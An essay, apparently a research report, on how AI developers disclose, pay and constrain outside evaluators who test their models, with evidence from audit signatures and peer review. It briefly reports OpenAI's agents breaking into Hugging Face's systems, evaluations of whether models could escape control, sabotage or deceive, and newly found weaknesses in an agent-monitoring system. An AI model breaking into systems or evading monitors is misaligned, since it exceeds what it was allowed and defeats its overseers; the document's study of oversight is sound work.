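Names also let readers connect one report with another. In the 2026 comparison, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception. If Apollo's methods miss a problem, all three companies may have missed it. If each company had credited "an independent evaluator", a reader would have counted three separate checks. Without a name, readers can still weigh a result to some extent, but they can't verify what the developer says about the source or see how often the field relies on the same few organisations.

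A named evaluator can correct the developer. Anthropic's account of the Eleos findings on Mythos Preview needed correcting, and outsiders could check it because they knew whose report to compare it with. xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok 4, which may well be true, but it didn't name them, so journalists and researchers had nobody else to ask.

Naming evaluators to penalise their errors is harder to defend, because they may also be penalised for being right. A company that publishes an embarrassing finding could lose clients. Two interviewees in the Audit Cards study pointed out that developers give outside evaluators access to proprietary models voluntarily, so a developer can withdraw it. Anonymity does little to prevent this, since the developer knows who tested its model. At most, it hides the evaluator's identity from other developers who might have become clients.

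There is some evidence that evaluators can be named without losing work. OpenAI and Meta each named Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular in 2026, so working openly for one developer had not stopped these organisations from working with a rival. But lists of named evaluators leave out any that lost their business or insisted on anonymity, and we don't know how many did.

An evaluator might also fear that being named would make it a target. Some evaluators handle models without safeguards or hold test questions that a thief would want, and a public dispute over a popular product could lead to harassment. These are good reasons to withhold a name in particular cases, but not as a general rule, since SecureBio and the US and UK government institutes test for biological risks under their own names. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, such as the government institutes in certain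 tests, prefer to keep their full findings private, but it still named those institutes, so an evaluator can be named even when its findings are sensitive.

The most serious objection to naming an evaluator in a system card is that readers can take the name as approval of the release. The evaluator may have spent two or three weeks testing an early version of the model for one kind of risk, but its name appears in a document that ends with the developer's decision to launch. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, has the final say over what goes into its cards, so the evaluator can't control the impression its name gives.

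Careful wording can fix much of this. "Apollo Research tested an early version for deliberate underperformance and took no part in the decision to release the model" would credit the work without using Apollo's reputation to support the launch. It also helps if the evaluator is free to publish its own account. But many people will read only the summary or a news story, where such qualifications are the first thing cut. If a developer has room only for the evaluator's name and not its role, the mention benefits the developer more than the reader.

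### When a category replaces the name

Suppose a developer writes that "an independent biosecurity group" tested its model. Is that enough?

Giving only the evaluator's category is enough to separate first-party from third-party work. The EvalEval Coalition would need only the category to sort its collection, which never merges the two and lists their scores side by side when a developer and an outsider have both reported one for the same model and test. Google DeepMind's reference to "civil society and commercial organizations" for Gemini 2.5 Pro was likewise more useful than saying nothing.

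Readers can infer a little about an evaluator's competence from a description such as "a biosecurity group", since such a group is more likely than a general software tester to notice that a laboratory protocol would fail. But the same description fits both a leading research organisation and a consultancy with two employees and no track record.

The word "independent" is close to useless for judging an evaluator's interests, because it is the developer's own verdict and can refer to several things. In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed six evaluators as having no governance ties to it. It listed only three of them, METR and the US and UK government institutes, as having no financial ties. The other three were Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular. A developer could call any of the six independent, and the reader would not know which sense applied.

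Identifying the evaluator only by category gives the public no way to hold it accountable. Readers who doubt the result can question only the developer. If the evaluator made a mistake, its client might drop it, but its public reputation would be unharmed and the next developer's readers would have no warning. Readers also can't tell whether similar phrases in other companies' cards refer to the same group.

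A developer could describe the group more fully, giving its size, its staff's qualifications, its fee arrangement and its earlier work. This would give readers much of what they need to judge the group's competence and interests. But few organisations test advanced models for biological risks, so a description detailed enough to be useful might also reveal who the group is.

Identifying sources by category instead of by name works better when less depends on each source. Staufer and colleagues identified their interviewees only by type of organisation and role, and only as far as each person was comfortable with. Readers can still see that five of the eight came from third-party organisations and one from an AI company, and can allow for a tilt towards outside evaluators' concerns. Anonymity is reasonable for these interviews because it helps people speak freely and the study does not depend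 on any single remark. A developer, by contrast, may rely on one outside test when it decides whether a model is safe to release. If it has to withhold the evaluator's name, it can still say so, and state whether the evaluator asked for this and what financial or governance ties exist between them.

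## Naming the individual people

A report can name an evaluation organisation without naming the people who ran the test, judged the answers and approved the text. There are four ways to name them, and each commits the person named to something different.

*Authorship* credits people with producing a document. Authors don't always agree with everything they publish, though readers usually assume they do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system of independent checks on the leading AI companies. The paper has 48 authors, and according to a note, only the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, necessarily endorses every claim in it.

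*Acknowledgement* thanks people for their help. They may never have seen the final text.

With a *signature*, as on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, a person takes responsibility for what the text says.

*Disclosure to a regulator alone* gives the regulator the person's name and keeps it from everyone else. The regulator can check qualifications and investigate mistakes, but the public has to trust it to do so.

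### OpenAI's list of red-teamers

In the GPT-4 system card of March 2023, OpenAI thanked 41 outside red-teamers by name. It added that taking part "is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies.

The disclaimer addresses the worry that a tester's name will lend support to a launch, but it doesn't cover whether the tester agrees with the reported findings. A red-teamer who thought OpenAI had played down a problem would be listed the same way as one who thought the card was fair.

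The names are in alphabetical order, with no employers, subjects or findings beside them. OpenAI had recruited specialists in fields as different as nuclear risk, education and healthcare, so a reader who wanted to know who had tested the model's chemistry would have to look up all 41 people and guess from their backgrounds. OpenAI was more specific about one organisation, crediting the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It reported the conclusion that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet.

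It is also hard to tell who is missing. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 experts, at least ten more than it listed as red-teamers. It separately thanked 14 people, including one of the red-teamers, for comments on drafts. The larger figure may include these commenters, or some testers may have asked OpenAI not to list them.

A list of names is useful even if it doesn't say what each person did. Later in 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* thanked 25 outside red-teamers for their work on the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. Three of them had also tested the original GPT-4. Readers can compare the two lists to see how much OpenAI relied on the same people, and can look up the red-teamers' publications and employers. OpenAI credited its own staff by role, including a lead for red teaming, but listed the outsiders in the acknowledgements, under the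 same disclaimer, without saying what any of them did.

OpenAI repeated the disclaimer in its credits for o1. Its *GPT-4o System Card* also described the testers collectively, as more than 100 people who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. These totals show that OpenAI recruited beyond the mostly English-speaking, Western group that tested GPT-4, but they don't show how many of the testers came from elsewhere.

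OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI models, with collaborating on one set of prompt injection tests, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It describes the people who tested dots by hand as "highly technical red-teamers deeply familiar with our models and systems", from teams inside and outside the company. That familiarity qualifies them to run the tests, but it also raises the question of how close they were to OpenAI, and the description doesn't include the number of outsiders. Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Mythos Preview when it left its psychiatrist anonymous but named Eleos AI Research.

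### Evidence from financial auditing

The main argument for naming individuals is that people will take more care over a result if their names are on it, because they will share the blame if it is wrong. Naming also lets readers follow a person's record from job to job. An organisation can keep its reputation after the staff who earned it have left, and a reader who knows only the organisation's name won't notice that they have gone.

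Naming people can also expose conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Unless the public knows who did an audit, it can't check whether the auditor observed that period.

Accounting is a good place to test the claim about care because researchers can compare audits from before and after several countries made firms name the *engagement partner*, the person in charge of a company's audit. They can't observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Large ones may mean that managers have manipulated the reported profits.

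Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied what happened after the United Kingdom required partners to sign the audit report. They compared British companies with matched American ones and with companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the change. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to hit an earnings threshold. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts, and companies' earnings figures became more informative. Audit fees also rose. The results generally supported the view that British audits had improved.

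Carcello and Li suggest, in a passage reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, that a partner who feels more accountable may do more work and have the audit team do more. That could explain the higher fees, but so could firms charging for extra legal risk. Financial analysts may have noticed the change too. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) reports that the number of analysts following British companies rose after the rule, relative to the number following companies in three countries where partners were already signing.

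The same kind of rule seems to have made little difference in the Netherlands. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* compared Dutch audits after the rule with earlier ones, and with audits in the UK, which did not adopt signatures at the same time. It found no substantial change on any of several measures.

The United States adopted a weaker form of naming after a long dispute. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies, suggested that partners sign their audit reports. The accounting firms objected that partners already cared about their reputations, that signing would expose them to lawsuits, and that a single name would misrepresent the work of a team.

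The board eventually settled for a separate public form, on which firms have had to name the partner for every audit report issued since 31 January 2017. The report itself still carries only the firm's signature. Steven Harris, then a board member, supported this compromise but thought partners would feel more responsible if they signed a widely read report than if they were named on a new form.

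Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tested the American rule in *What's in a Name?* They compared companies whose audit reports came out in the first five months under the rule with the same companies a year earlier. Fees and several measures of audit quality had gone up.

But they might have been rising anyway, so the researchers checked whether they had risen more than in two comparison groups: companies that had already disclosed the partner's name at their annual shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Eight of the nine measures of quality now showed no statistically significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the early disclosers, but not significantly relative to the other group.

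A study can miss a real effect because its data are too noisy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore checked how large an effect could have been missed despite the eight null results, and concluded that it was at most a third of a standard deviation on any measure. That rules out a large improvement in the first year but not a modest one.

In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) reported higher quality, higher fees and shorter delays in the same first year. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that an earlier version of that study compared the first year of naming only with the year before. They saw a similar improvement in their own data, but most of it disappeared once they added the comparison groups. Their more cautious conclusion is therefore better supported.

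Naming may also have made American auditors defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that they issued more warnings that a company might not survive, and that their rate of false alarms rose. An AI evaluator who had to sign a report might likewise rate every model as potentially dangerous. A few false alarms would be better than a missed danger, but readers would learn nothing from a warning on every model.

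There is less evidence on whether a personal record is useful. Supporters of the American rule expected investors to use it to judge each partner's past work. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) recounts that early studies found no significant market reaction when the names were released. But a record takes years to build, and investors have little to react to in a name they have never seen before.

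Naming may do more for AI evaluation than the American result suggests. American auditors already faced inspections, lawsuits and their firms' internal controls, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. AI evaluators face less of this, so being named could matter more to them. However, naming puts pressure on people only if others can tell good work from bad. Auditors work to detailed standards, and when a company collapses soon after a clean report, its auditor comes under suspicion. If an AI evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the mistake may never be discovered.

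### Signed peer review

Many journals don't tell authors who reviewed their papers. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues ran a randomised trial of telling them. They sent each of 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to two reviewers, and randomly chose which one the authors would be able to identify. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer that was, then rated each review from 1 to 5.

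The named reviewers averaged 3.09 and the anonymous ones 3.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.19 points in favour of naming to 0.12 points against it, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how long they took or what they recommended.

Naming made reviewers less willing to take part. Among those told that the authors would learn their names, 35% declined, compared with 23% of the others. The interval around this 12-percentage-point difference is wide, from almost zero to 24 points.

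The trial only partly matches AI evaluation. The *BMJ* revealed reviewers' names to the authors, not to the public, whereas an AI developer usually already knows who is testing its model. Employees of an evaluation organisation may also find it harder to refuse an assignment than a reviewer does. But losing volunteers could be more serious in AI evaluation. A journal can often replace a reviewer who refuses, while a developer looking for virologists with the right laboratory experience has fewer people to ask.

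### Reasons to leave people out

Anyone who tests a popular product risks harassment. Some of OpenAI's red-teamers tested how GPT-4 handled politics and values, and testers can attract abuse on these subjects whatever they conclude. Individuals may get hostile messages at home, whereas an organisation can have its press office deal with them.

Testers may also fear for their careers. An outside expert's employer might sell services to the developer or hope for a research grant from it. As with organisations, leaving a name out of the public report hides it from other companies but not from the developer that arranged the testing. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These could protect testers from some lawsuits, but wouldn't require a company to hire someone whose last report embarrassed it.

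Specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have a further reason for caution, because a public list could reveal to a hostile government or terrorist group who has seen what an unrestricted model can do. OpenAI didn't label the weapons experts on its GPT-4 list, but a web search would probably identify some of them. Being named in a system card adds little exposure for the many specialists who already publish under their own names, but the added risk could be serious for someone whose other work is secret.

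Government officials normally speak for an institution and may have no say over what it publishes. Naming a junior official could direct public anger at someone who only ran the test, rather than at the minister or director who approved the report. For most government work, it makes more sense to name the institution and a senior official who can answer for it.

Anonymity can also help people speak freely, which is why Staufer and colleagues offered it to their interviewees. It could matter just as much on a panel rating how dangerous a model is, since a specialist who disagrees with everyone else might keep quiet if their name were attached to their rating. The *BMJ* trial is mildly reassuring, because naming reviewers did not significantly change what they recommended. But an evaluator may depend on a handful of developers for work, whereas a reviewer's livelihood rarely depends on the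 author of one paper.

These are good reasons to protect particular people, but they don't justify leaving everyone out. The director of an evaluation organisation and the executives who decide to release a model are usually public figures already.

### What partial disclosure can do

One compromise is to describe evaluators as a group, as Staufer and colleagues allow. This gives readers much of what they need to judge competence and can reveal a shared bias, as OpenAI's figures on languages and countries might. But it omits the personal record and probably loses most of any extra care evaluators take when their names are on the work. Readers also can't check the description or look for conflicts of interest that it leaves out.

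Combined figures also hide differences within the group. The three SecureBio experts who questioned GPT-5.5 had a total of 36 years of laboratory experience. That could mean 12 years each, or 30 years for one person and three each for the others. Listing each expert's experience separately would be more informative, but in a small field it might also identify them.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to review and authorise results before releasing them. The report must identify who authorised it, unless the laboratory has a valid reason not to. The laboratory's technical records must also identify who carried out each activity and who checked the data. The public learns who approved the report, and the laboratory can trace a mistake to the person who made it without publishing that person's name.

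A system card could use the same arrangement. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the original tests. With a named authoriser, readers would know who approved the original scores and who approved the correction. In the appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation on safeguards and its leadership made the final decision. Naming an authoriser would identify a specific person who could answer questions.

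Naming only the person who authorised the report's release keeps someone accountable for releasing it but omits most of the information about who did the testing. This suits a test with an answer key better than an observer's judgement. Someone at Anthropic could confirm that the psychiatrist held the sessions with Mythos Preview as described, but that wouldn't help readers weigh the diagnosis. The accounting firms' complaint applies here too, because a single name can make one person look responsible for a whole team's work. "Authorised for release by" is therefore better wording than "evaluated by". The evidence from auditing also gives little reason to expect that naming an authoriser would, by itself, make the testing much better.

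A regulator or professional registry could instead hold the names in confidence. It could link a person's work for different employers, notice repeated mistakes and check that people had observed cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, with powers that could include revoking accreditation. Such a body could hold evaluators to account without publishing their names. A regulator can also collect names in order to publish them, as with the American audit form, so a rule has to specify whether the names will be published or kept confidential.

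Under confidential registration, the regulator keeps a record of individual evaluators, but the public cannot use it. Readers have to trust that the regulator is competent and willing to act against well-connected evaluators. A registry of people who test models for weapons risks would also be an attractive target for spies, and one breach could expose everyone listed.

A registry could assign each evaluator a permanent number to print in reports. Readers could then see that the same person had assessed several models, and whether later work contradicted their findings, without learning the person's name. But the field is so small that colleagues might work out the name from two or three reports on the same narrow subject.

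## Independence and the right to publish

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had "required review and approval" of the post (METR, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems, and said that it could not veto their findings. A reader who sees only METR's name beside a result can't tell under what kind of arrangement METR produced it.

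An evaluator is independent to the extent that it could have reached and published a finding the developer didn't want. That depends on who selected the evaluator, who paid it, what it could see, who chose its method and who controlled publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, an academic who tests a released chatbot with her own grant can publish what she likes but can't see inside the model, while a contractor in the developer's offices may see almost everything but need permission to publish any of it. None of the seven outside reports in the Audit Cards study disclosed how the evaluator got the job or who paid it.

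### Selection

A developer that volunteers for outside testing normally picks its own tester. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies could use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Evaluators have privileged access, she said, but "they know that it comes at a cost". Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

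Developers can also turn an evaluator away. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. If a card leaves out an evaluator that tested earlier models, the reader can't tell whether the evaluator was too busy or never got the model.

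Some developers also vet individual testers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the staff involved need OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but a developer could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. A report should disclose whether the developer approved the evaluator's staff, and whether it rejected anyone or refused another evaluator who asked to do the same work.

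According to one of Reuters' sources, companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks between competitors, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company, and few organisations can do this work.

### Payment

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. The company says payment is never contingent on the results. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator on a fixed fee could still lose future contracts worth far more than that fee if its report is harsh. This is the main weakness of "auditee pays" arrangements, in which a company pays whoever checks it. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and urgent work on other ways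 to pay.

Alternatively, developers could pay into a pooled fund, and a separate body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it. The industry would still bear the cost, but no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The separate body would have to choose the evaluators as well as pay them, because evaluators would still have a reason to please a developer that could choose among them. Even then, evaluators would need the developer's cooperation to get access. Brundage and colleagues propose similar funding, from AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers, for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors.

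Some evaluators refuse fees. METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have provided access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Free use of a model is less tempting than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with it, but it has value and the developer can withdraw it, so it belongs in the report. The names of any donors who pay the salaries instead also belong there, since those donors may have strong views about AI.

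An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, which Anthropic will fund directly. But the two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025, and they operate a business group together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An unwelcome report could put both that partnership and the evaluation contract at risk. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

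### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

The research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Most readers assumed that the test belonged to an outside organisation and that its problems were secret.

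OpenAI paid for Epoch's benchmark and had access to a large part of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch had not told them about the funding. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper when o3 was announced, and a post on LessWrong in January 2025 started a public dispute over the omission.

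Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. Epoch measured a score of about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, but its run differed from OpenAI's in model version, computing power and possibly the problems used, so the gap between the scores doesn't show cheating. However, readers couldn't properly judge OpenAI's original claim without knowing that it had funded the benchmark and, more importantly, that it held many of the answers. Reports should disclose funding and access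 to the answers separately, because a developer can have either without the other.

### Access and what it lets an evaluator conclude

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. They had planned two days at OpenAI, but the investigation took six days over three visits, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. So the time and records a company provides can determine which methods an evaluator is able to use.

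*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It then proposes three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
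| AL2 | Grey-box: testers also get a limited view of the model's internals | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can examine the internals fully and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

AL1 lets evaluators find some vulnerabilities and give basic assurance. With AL2, they can draw out the model's abilities more effectively. For example, they may be able to see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which shows how close it came to a different answer and makes scores less noisy. AL3 probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk. Evaluators can retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability emerges, and examine its internal activity for signs that don't appear in its outputs.

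Access matters most when an evaluator finds nothing, because it may have lacked the tools or time to draw out an ability the model has. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. A negative result after a few days deserves less confidence than one after a month, even from the same organisation.

Giving testers more access also creates risks for the developer. Testers could use next-word probabilities to infer details such as a model's size, and people who have learned how one company's safeguards work could take that knowledge to a competitor. Overseeing testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. That seems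 right for most document leaks, but evaluators will still remember what they learned.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels have a confusingly similar abbreviation, AAL, but they describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. A typical finding would be that a model showed no sign of a given ability under stated conditions, if the company described the model accurately.
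- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can also draw conclusions about risks across the company, such as those from models that only its employees use.
- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully. It could reach firmer conclusions about the whole organisation, but could not yet exclude serious deception.
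- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the top two levels technically or organisationally feasible yet. So no current evaluator, even one working in the developer's offices, can honestly claim to have ruled out deception by the developer.

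An evaluator can rank high on one scale and low on the other. With AL3 access, it could know one model thoroughly but not know whether the company was using a more capable one internally. Reports should therefore describe the evaluator's access and list the company's statements that the evaluator accepted without checking. METR did much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol, listing the versions it had tested, its access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's harness and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about key claims.

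A public review may rely on evidence that stays private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, and said that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Without this statement, readers might have assumed that METR approved of the omissions.

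### Choice of method

An evaluator can choose its own methods but have little say over what it evaluates. OpenAI plans to have METR assess misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. But it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Even if METR assesses this run very well, it could miss a problem in another. Its report should therefore state who set the scope and what METR had proposed.

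Evaluators also need to keep their tests private. A developer that stores an evaluator's prompts could study them or train its next model on them. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute for its late 2025 comparison that they neither logged nor kept evaluators' inputs and outputs, although some of Google DeepMind's evaluators agreed to share theirs. Anthropic used a setting that prevents storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible. An evaluator's report should confirm which arrangement applied.

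### OpenAI's contract terms

Developers usually negotiate access under private contracts, so the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025.

Under one excerpt, evaluators may make non-commercial use of their work for research and academic publication, provided they do not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. They must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing it.

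The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work that the evaluator created or discovered by using them. If an evaluator asks an unreleased model 500 questions and finds that it answered 40% correctly, both the answers and the score are confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so a launch by that date can lift the restriction for the released version.

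The restriction may never lift for other versions. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models, and OpenAI often gives testers early snapshots or models that don't refuse harmful requests, neither of which it normally releases to the public. On a plain reading, results from these models stay confidential after the launch, although those results may be the best evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards.

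Another excerpt makes the contract's own terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. One excerpt does end the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research based on a publicly available version. But companies will usually have replaced the model within two years.

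OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their differing vocabulary suggests that they come from more than one contract, so they may not all apply to the same evaluator.

OpenAI reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both reasons are legitimate, since OpenAI gives evaluators information that would be useful to competitors, and outsiders can misunderstand how a system works. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as they don't gain undue influence over the conclusions. In September 2026, OpenAI added that developers should get time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings come out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for flaws that attackers could exploit.

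These reasons justify less control than the contract gives OpenAI. A right to remove secrets would protect confidentiality, and a right to comment would deal with most errors, since the developer could publish a reply if the evaluator disagreed. The approval clause goes further because its published wording doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI might use the clause only for the two purposes it gives, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

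METR used a narrower form of approval in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. According to METR, each company could approve which pieces of its evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the report.

### Publication terms by developer

The Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025 shows how much the terms varied.

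| Developer and model | Evaluators' right to publish | Control of the developer's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic wrote its own summary of the findings |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | With approval for tests before release; without approval for independent tests of the released model | OpenAI checked its summaries with evaluators but had the final say over the system card |
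| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review and possible redaction | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Without approval after release | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No mention of outside testing | No mention of outside testing |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but the only evaluator it named answers to a Chinese ministry. A right to publish does little for readers if the evaluator doesn't want to use it or needs someone else's permission.

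OpenAI's two rules are also less balanced than they look, because the approval rule covers the work for which evaluators need OpenAI's help, such as testing a model before release or without its safeguards. Evaluators don't need approval for independent tests of a deployed model, but they could run many of those as ordinary customers.

A developer needs the final say over its own system card, but this becomes a problem when the card is the only public account of an outside evaluator's work. If the evaluator can publish its own report, readers can compare the two. Otherwise, the developer should state in the card that it wrote the summary and whether the evaluator agreed with it.

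### METR's report on GPT-5

METR published a full report on GPT-5 in August 2025, in addition to the summary in OpenAI's system card. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research, survive and spread outside human control, or sabotage the people working with it. It concluded that any of these was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, although it had to rely partly on information from OpenAI that it couldn't fully check.

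The report included a note on independence, like the one METR later attached to its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that the approval requirement did not apply to any other report on its website, which was no longer true by June 2026.

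OpenAI had no reason to let a false criticism of its own model through, so statements unfavourable to GPT-5 are, if anything, more credible for having passed its review. The reassuring conclusion needs more caution. METR is unlikely to have put its name to a claim it thought was false, but the note left open whether OpenAI had asked for changes, and readers couldn't tell what a franker version might have added.

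The involvement of communications staff is a further reason for caution, because their job is to look after the company's image rather than to check for secrets or factual errors. OpenAI may have involved them for an innocent reason, such as coordinating the publication date. The note would have been more useful if METR had also stated what kinds of changes OpenAI requested and whether METR accepted them.

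Even so, METR was right to include the note. Without it, the report would have looked like METR's other work, and readers would have trusted it more than the arrangement justified.

A note can't help when a report is never published. Suppose a company commissions ten evaluations, and three find serious problems. If it approves all seven favourable reports and only one of the others, the public sees one bad result in eight instead of three in ten. Every published report could be accurate, but together they would understate how often the evaluations found serious problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has blocked a report like this, but its contract terms might prevent an evaluator from revealing it. Some unwelcome findings do get published. In October 2026, METR published work in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's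 system for monitoring its agents.

Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after getting OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Formal editorial independence wouldn't remove this pressure, because the developer could still choose not to invite anyone next time.

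### Embedded evaluators

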